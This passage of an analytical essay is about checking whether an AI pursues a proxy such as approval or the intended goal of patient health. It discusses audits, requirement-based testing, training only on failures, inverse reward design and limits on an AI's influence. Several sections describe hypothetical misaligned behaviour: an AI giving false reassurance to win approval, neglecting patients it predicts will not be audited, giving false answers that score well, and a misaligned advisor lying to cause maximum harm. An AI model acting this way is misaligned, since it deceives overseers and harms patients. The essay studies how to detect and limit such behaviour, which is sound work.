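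Weaker assumptions widen these ranges. If the AI's model can differ slightly from the real probabilities, the figures of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88 in a simulation by Bellot and colleagues. If the AI pursues its own definition of "well", and at least 90% of people who are really well meet it, the figures are −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known link between that definition and really being well, both figures are −1 and observers learn nothing from the AI's behaviour. This could happen with a reward-seeking model like those in the OpenAI and Apollo Research study. Observers also learn nothing if they know that blood pressure will work differently in the new environment but not how.

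### Can behaviour show whether an AI expects to do harm?

Bellot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness. They call a decision fair, from the AI's point of view, if its model predicts the same result for a person as it would if that person had belonged to another group, such as another sex. Suppose 70% of the men who receive a treatment do well. The AI's model might imply that anywhere from none to all of these men would have done well if they had been women, so the difference from the actual rate could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3. Whatever the data, this range is always 1 wide and includes zero. Behaviour can therefore never prove that the AI considers its decision unfair, because the difference could be zero, or even roughly fair, because the difference could also be large.

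Behaviour reveals something about harm, but it may not reveal how much harm an AI's model predicts. In the earlier trial, 60% of patients survived untreated and 70% survived with treatment. An AI that had learned these results perfectly could have a model in which the treatment leaves nobody worse off, or one in which it leaves 30% of patients worse off. (The formula in the paper gives a different range, but it can't be right, because it implies that everyone is harmed when everyone does well under both options.) The AI could choose the treatment in either case, so its choices wouldn't show whether its model predicts a great deal of harm.

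### Asking, and looking inside

People could also ask evaluators directly how likely they think a short log is to hide a failure, which would give Lang and colleagues' method the figure it needs. Evaluators could also question the AI about what they didn't see. But if training rewards answers that look good, a false answer may score as well as a true one.

An AI's internal workings may reveal what its behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice matches his bet. Two opposite goals could explain her action. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

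If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets if that chance is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and bets if it is below half. People could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but to interpret her play they would again need assumptions about how her goals lead to her choices.

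Reading the program works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. The variables in a neural network have no labels, so researchers would first have to find the part that represents Alice's chances and show that it affects her decision as they think it does.

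## How can one keep an unmeasured goal and still limit the loss?

The clinic can find out how patients are doing by looking for some of the people who missed the follow-up call, without having to understand its AI's internal workings. The law of decreasing credibility describes a tradeoff for data researchers already have, and Manski notes that better data can ease it. If even a search can't show whether a system meets the goal, people can test the system on requirements that played no part in its training, penalise only the errors they are sure of, or restrict how much it can change.

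### Tracing a random sample of the missing patients

Suppose the clinic picks 100 people at random from the 60% of B's patients it failed to reach, and its staff find all of them. If 75 are well, B's overall success rate is about

0.36 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.81

where 0.36 is the share of all B's patients whom the clinic had already recorded as well. Only sampling error remains. The standard error is 0.60 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.026, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.86. A's rate can't be above 0.64 whatever happened to its own missing patients, so B is better. The clinic reached this conclusion without assuming anything about people who miss calls, and 57 well patients out of 100 would have been enough.

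The selection has to be random, because the 100 people easiest to find may be unusually healthy or ill. It also has to come after the advice, because an AI that could predict which patients the clinic would trace could look after those patients and neglect the rest.

Ordinary records are a poor substitute. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, compare a cheap survey that some people don't answer with an expensive one that reaches everybody. They judge each survey by its largest possible mean squared error, with no assumptions about the missing people:

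cheap survey: ¼ × (p²/n + (1 − p)²)

complete survey: ¼ × 1/n

Here p is the response rate and n is the number of outcomes obtained. The estimate from the cheap survey is the midpoint of its range. As n grows, p²/n shrinks towards zero but (1 − p)² stays the same. For version B, p is 0.4, so the cheap survey's figure never falls below 0.09, which corresponds to an error of 30 percentage points. A survey that traces all of three randomly chosen patients has a figure of 0.083, so by this measure it is better than any number of ordinary records.

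Three patients are still far too few to rely on. Someone who is confident that the missing patients resemble the others would also value the ordinary records much more. The choice also depends on cost. If an ordinary record costs $1 and fully tracing a patient costs $50, the complete survey is better for version B once the budget exceeds about $138. For version A, where only 10% of outcomes are missing, the threshold is about $4,900.

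Because the clinic already has some records, it can get a more precise estimate by sampling only the patients whose records are missing. Sampling 100 of them gives a standard error of at most 0.03, compared with up to 0.05 for 100 patients drawn from everyone who used B.

The idea was already around in 1954, when William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey assessed the Kinsey study of male sexual behaviour. Dominitz and Manski (2018) recall in *More data or better data* that the three statisticians thought it worth spending far more to interview one person who had refused than to interview somebody new. Dominitz and Manski regret that nobody followed this up.

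### When staff cannot find everyone

Some of the 100 will have moved or died, or will refuse to talk. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) handles this by applying worst-case bounds only to the people the second search also misses. Suppose the clinic's staff find 80 of the 100, and 60 of those are well. Then between 60 and 80 of the 100 are well, and B's rate is between 0.72 and 0.84 before sampling error. Sampling error widens this range to about 0.66 to 0.89, still above A's maximum.

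If staff find only 60 people, of whom 45 are well, the range is 0.63 to 0.87 and overlaps A's. The audit would still be useful because, ignoring sampling error, B is better if at least two of the 40 people they couldn't find are well.

Coppock and colleagues tried the method in a survey experiment on how news articles affect people's views of political division. Of 1,980 participants, 536 didn't complete the second survey. The researchers picked 100 of these at random and offered them $4 instead of $1, and 72 replied. With these replies, the range for the article's effect on a scale from 0 to 6 shrank from [−1.54, 1.71] to [−0.34, 0.57]. The new range still included zero, so they couldn't tell whether the article had any effect, but they could rule out a large one.

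The method assumes that people give the same answer in the second search as they would have given in the first. That assumption could fail if the clinic traces patients at 15 months and counts those who are well then as having been well at 12 months, or if it offers a payment that makes people eager to please.

Auditing a random sample can change an estimate substantially. HIV clinics in four provinces of Zambia had lost touch with 17% of 165,464 patients. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients*, randomly selected about a tenth of the lost patients and sent health workers to look for them. The estimate of two-year mortality rose from 1.9% to 7.0%, so it would have been badly wrong to assume that the lost patients were doing about as well as the rest.

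The health workers couldn't confirm a quarter of the people they looked for as either alive or dead, and the 7.0% is in effect calculated as if these people were like the ones they traced. Of the traced patients, 17% had died, so the share of deaths among everyone the workers looked for could be anywhere from about 13% to 38% (ignoring the survey's weights).

An audit can also fail almost completely. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* describes a Ugandan clinic that lost touch with 806 patients and had contact details for only 406. Staff looked for those 406 but couldn't locate 230. Of the other 176, 107 had died and 69 had moved to another clinic, so anywhere from 13% to 91% of the 806 could have died. Collecting good contact details at the first visit is probably the cheapest part of any audit.

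Audits are too small and slow to train an AI on directly, and a developer who uses them to choose among many versions will be misled by luck. Suppose the clinic audited 20 equally good versions, checking 100 missing patients for each, and 75% of all missing patients were well under every version. The best-looking version would typically have about 83 well patients in its sample. The clinic would need a new sample to find out how good its chosen version is.

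### Requirements that the system has not seen

An audit works when somebody can eventually discover the outcome. For goals like "drive safely and comfortably", there may be no single outcome to look up. In the framework that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call Aligned-PAC, people express their intention as a large collection of specific requirements, train a system on some of them, and test it on others. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard kind of guarantee in learning theory.)

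Each requirement consists of a type of case, a score from 0 to 1 for how badly the system does in a case, and the highest acceptable average score. The clinic might require that the AI fail to recommend urgent care to no more than 2% of patients who describe a heart attack. Doing better than the limit on one requirement doesn't make up for missing another, which matters for rare dangers. A self-driving car can get a better average score by imitating human drivers slightly better on wide roads, even if it handles hazards much worse, but it would fail a separate requirement about hazards.

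Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure how far a system falls short by squaring the amount by which its average score exceeds each limit and averaging the squares over the requirements. Their *mis-alignment gap* is this figure for the whole population of requirements minus the figure for the training requirements. A system with a large gap has learned to satisfy the requirements it trained on without satisfying the others.

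Their first theorem gives enough fresh requirements, N, and examples per requirement, k, to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

N = 8 × ln(4/δ) ÷ ε²

k = 1/ε

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The testers draw 3,506 fresh requirements and try 10 examples of each. They also draw a training requirement 3,506 times, with 10 new examples each time, which makes 70,120 examples in all. Ten examples aren't enough to judge any one requirement accurately, and the resulting noise inflates the average squared violation by up to 0.025. Sampling the requirements adds an error of up to 0.025. The fresh and training averages are therefore each within 0.05 of their true values, and the difference between them is within 0.1 of the true difference.

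An error of 0.1 is quite imprecise because it applies to squared violations. A system that exceeded its limit by 30 percentage points on every unseen requirement would have an average squared violation of only 0.09, so this test couldn't reliably distinguish it from a system that met them all. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate version of the test needs far fewer examples, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in general, no method can avoid the rapid growth in the number of requirements.

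They also offer a test that needs fewer examples, which a system passes only if it stays within the limit on every requirement drawn. Suppose the system exceeds its limit by more than 10 percentage points on more than 10% of requirements. With 35 examples, a test of one such requirement detects the violation at least half the time, so each randomly drawn requirement has at least a 5% chance of making the system fail. The chance that it passes 60 in a row is then at most 0.95⁶⁰, or slightly under 5%. The 60 tests take 2,100 examples in total. However, a system that only just meets its requirements will usually fail by chance.

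In both tests, the developer has to finish the system first. If the developer changes the system after a failed test, the new version has to be tested on fresh requirements. The paper leaves open how many requirements a system must train on before it does well on new ones.

Training a system to meet even the known requirements could take a lot of computation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models missed, then picking one of the models at random for each use. Their guarantee assumes that some model could meet every requirement by a margin. For 100 requirements and an effective margin of 0.1, it requires over 24,000 rounds of training, though far fewer might work in practice. The guarantee also covers only the average over the models, so some of them could still violate a requirement badly.

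The most important assumption is that the requirements represent what people want. If all of the clinic's requirements concern the text of the conversation, such as mentioning side effects and explaining terms, an AI could satisfy all 3,506 and still leave its patients ill. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could write the requirements, but they warn that this AI might share blind spots with the system under test. The test can also miss rare requirements. If only 1% of the requirements concern heart attacks, the 60-requirement test has a 55% chance of including none of them. A developer who already knows that a requirement is vital should include it in every test.

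### Learning only from failures

It is often much easier to show that an answer is wrong than to show that it is right. If a program fails a test, it has a bug. If it passes, the test simply didn't find one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured the difference with Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Problems | Check | Passing answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that the check catches |
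|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (TACO) | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| Programming (CodeContests) | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Format and rule checks | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Mathematics (OlympiadBench) | The model looks for errors in its own answers | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The first four checks reject only wrong answers, because they test conditions that every correct answer must satisfy. When the model checked its own mathematics, about 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Even when a check catches most errors, most of the answers that pass can still be wrong. The TACO figures imply that about 94% of the model's answers were wrong, so the 12% of wrong answers that passed the check outnumbered the correct answers.

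Ordinary training with a verifier rewards every answer that passes, including these. The method that Xu and colleagues propose, called NOPO, doesn't reward any. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and training only makes the rejected ones less likely, with a pressure on each proportional to

(share of the 16 that pass) × 2 ÷ (1 + (original probability ÷ current probability)^β)

Both factors limit the damage from training on failures alone, which teaches the model what to avoid but not what to do. One factor sets the pressure to zero when none of the 16 answers passes, because making them all less likely might only produce new mistakes. The other weakens the pressure on answers that have already become rare. With β = 1, this second factor is 1 for an answer as likely as before training and 0.18 for one a tenth as likely.

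On average over the five sets of problems, Qwen3-4B originally solved 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Ordinary training raised this to 48.9% and NOPO to 52.9%. The larger Qwen3-8B went from 44.9% to 48.3% with ordinary training and 52.1% with NOPO. NOPO also improved results on programming problems from other sources, where ordinary training helped little or not at all.

The comparison depends heavily on the number of attempts, though. These are the shares of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once:

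| Attempts | Before training | Ordinary training | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

Ordinary training is much better for someone who uses the model's first answer. Sixteen attempts help only if somebody can recognise the correct one, and NOPO is meant for problems where no complete check exists. The researchers could count the successes because their benchmarks came with answers.

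NOPO also cannot correct errors that the check never catches. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, 4 are wrong but pass, and the check rejects the other 8. If training eliminated the rejected answers and kept the others in the same proportion, the share of right answers would double from 25% to 50%, but the share of undetected errors would double too. On OlympiadBench, where Qwen3-8B flagged under 9% of its own errors, NOPO did slightly worse than ordinary training.

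The clinic could train its AI this way not to recommend dangerous drug combinations. Like any limit, that wouldn't teach the AI to make patients well, so the clinic would still need the audit.

### Acting on several possible goals

Another approach is to give the system a set of possible goals and have it choose something acceptable for all of them. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the goal. That reward presumably led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, so the system considers every goal for which the reward would have worked well there. In a new situation, where these goals may conflict, the system acts cautiously.

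Suppose the clinic chose approval as the reward after a pilot in which all the advice was honest. Either approval or health could have been the real goal, since in the pilot the advice that did well on one also did well on the other. Later the AI discovers that it can raise approval with false reassurance. In this invented example, each option has a score out of 100 under each possible goal:

| Advice | If approval is the goal | If health is the goal |
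|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 80 |
| False reassurance | 85 | 20 |

An AI that maximizes the written reward chooses false reassurance. If it instead picks the option with the best worst case, it chooses honesty, whose worst case is 70, compared with 20 for false reassurance. If it averages over the goals, weighting each by its probability, it chooses honesty whenever the probability that health is the goal exceeds 20%.

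Minimax regret needs a common scale for the two goals, and people's choices don't supply one. If the clinic divides all the health scores by ten, honesty could fall short of the better option by up to 15 points and false reassurance by at most 6, so an AI using minimax regret would switch to false reassurance. The set of goals also has to include the true one without being so broad that no action is acceptable, as does the list of theories behind a guardrail.

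Feedback can narrow the set of possible goals, but only within limits. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) work out these limits for a simple case in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. A system generates several responses and must pick a good one, and each possible goal classifies every response as good or bad. Suppose we take some pairs of responses and decide, for each pair, which response is good and which bad. The *alignment dimension* is the largest number of pairs for which every combination of decisions matches some goal in the set. A set of 1,000 goals has a dimension of at most nine, because ten pairs allow 1,024 combinations.

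They prove that a system can learn to pick good responses reliably if and only if the dimension is finite. If every classification is possible, no amount of feedback is enough. The theorem also assumes that people label the training responses correctly, which the clinic's raters can't do for effects on health.

### Limiting how much an AI can change

A designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares the goal can limit its influence. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that advises on whom to treat. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for an untreated patient. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment and decides which facts about each patient the AI may see. An aligned AI reports truthfully how those facts relate to the need for treatment. A misaligned AI lies to do as much harm as possible,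 but its report must be consistent with what the designer already knows.

Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only a fact that separates 10% of patients from the rest. At best, those 10% all need treatment and the AI's report leads the designer to treat them, for a gain of 10 per hundred patients. At worst, none of them needs it and a lying AI gets them treated anyway, for a loss of 10. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, and the designer knows that only 30% need it.

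If 40% of patients need treatment, a misaligned AI has more room to lie. Suppose a fact splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the 40% are exactly those who need treatment. The AI could report instead that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with the overall rate the designer knows. The designer then treats 60 of every 100 patients, none of whom need it.

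| What the AI can separate from the rest | Best case per 100 patients | Worst case per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% | +20 | −20 |
| 40% | +40 | −60 |

The right choice depends on the probability that the AI is misaligned. If it is below one third, the designer does best to reveal the fact that separates 40%. If it is between one third and one half, revealing a fact that separates just under 20% is better. If it is above one half, the designer should show the AI nothing.

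These calculations use only the best and worst cases, and real systems will mostly fall between them. The designer also has to know the need for treatment beforehand and be able to withhold information from the AI. Withholding information is hard when the AI talks to patients, since they may tell it almost anything.

The principle of limiting influence is easier to apply. If the clinic lets a new version advise only 5% of its patients, choosing the wrong version for them can reduce the number of healthy patients by at most 5 per hundred across the whole clinic. Finding out how those patients fare afterwards can justify a larger share. But if the new version is better, the other 95% go without it in the meantime. Limiting the number of patients also gives little protection if one piece of bad advice can harm people outside the clinic.

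### What to state when using a proxy

Developers will still often train on a proxy, because it is fast and cheap. They can at least make the choice open to criticism by publishing four things beforehand. For the clinic, these would be:

- **The intended goal.** Patients are well a year after receiving advice.
- **Its range.** The share who are well is between 54% and 64% with A and between 36% and 96% with B. If the clinic quotes anything narrower, it gives the assumption that produced it.
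- **The assumed link.** The version with higher approval leaves at least as many patients well. The clinic has no earlier comparison of versions to support this, and for A and B it requires more than half of B's missing patients to be ill.
- **The planned check.** On a stated date, staff will look for 100 randomly chosen patients among those missing from B's records. If at least 57 are well, counting anyone they can't find as ill, the clinic will switch to B. If fewer are well, it will trace more patients, including some of A's, before deciding.
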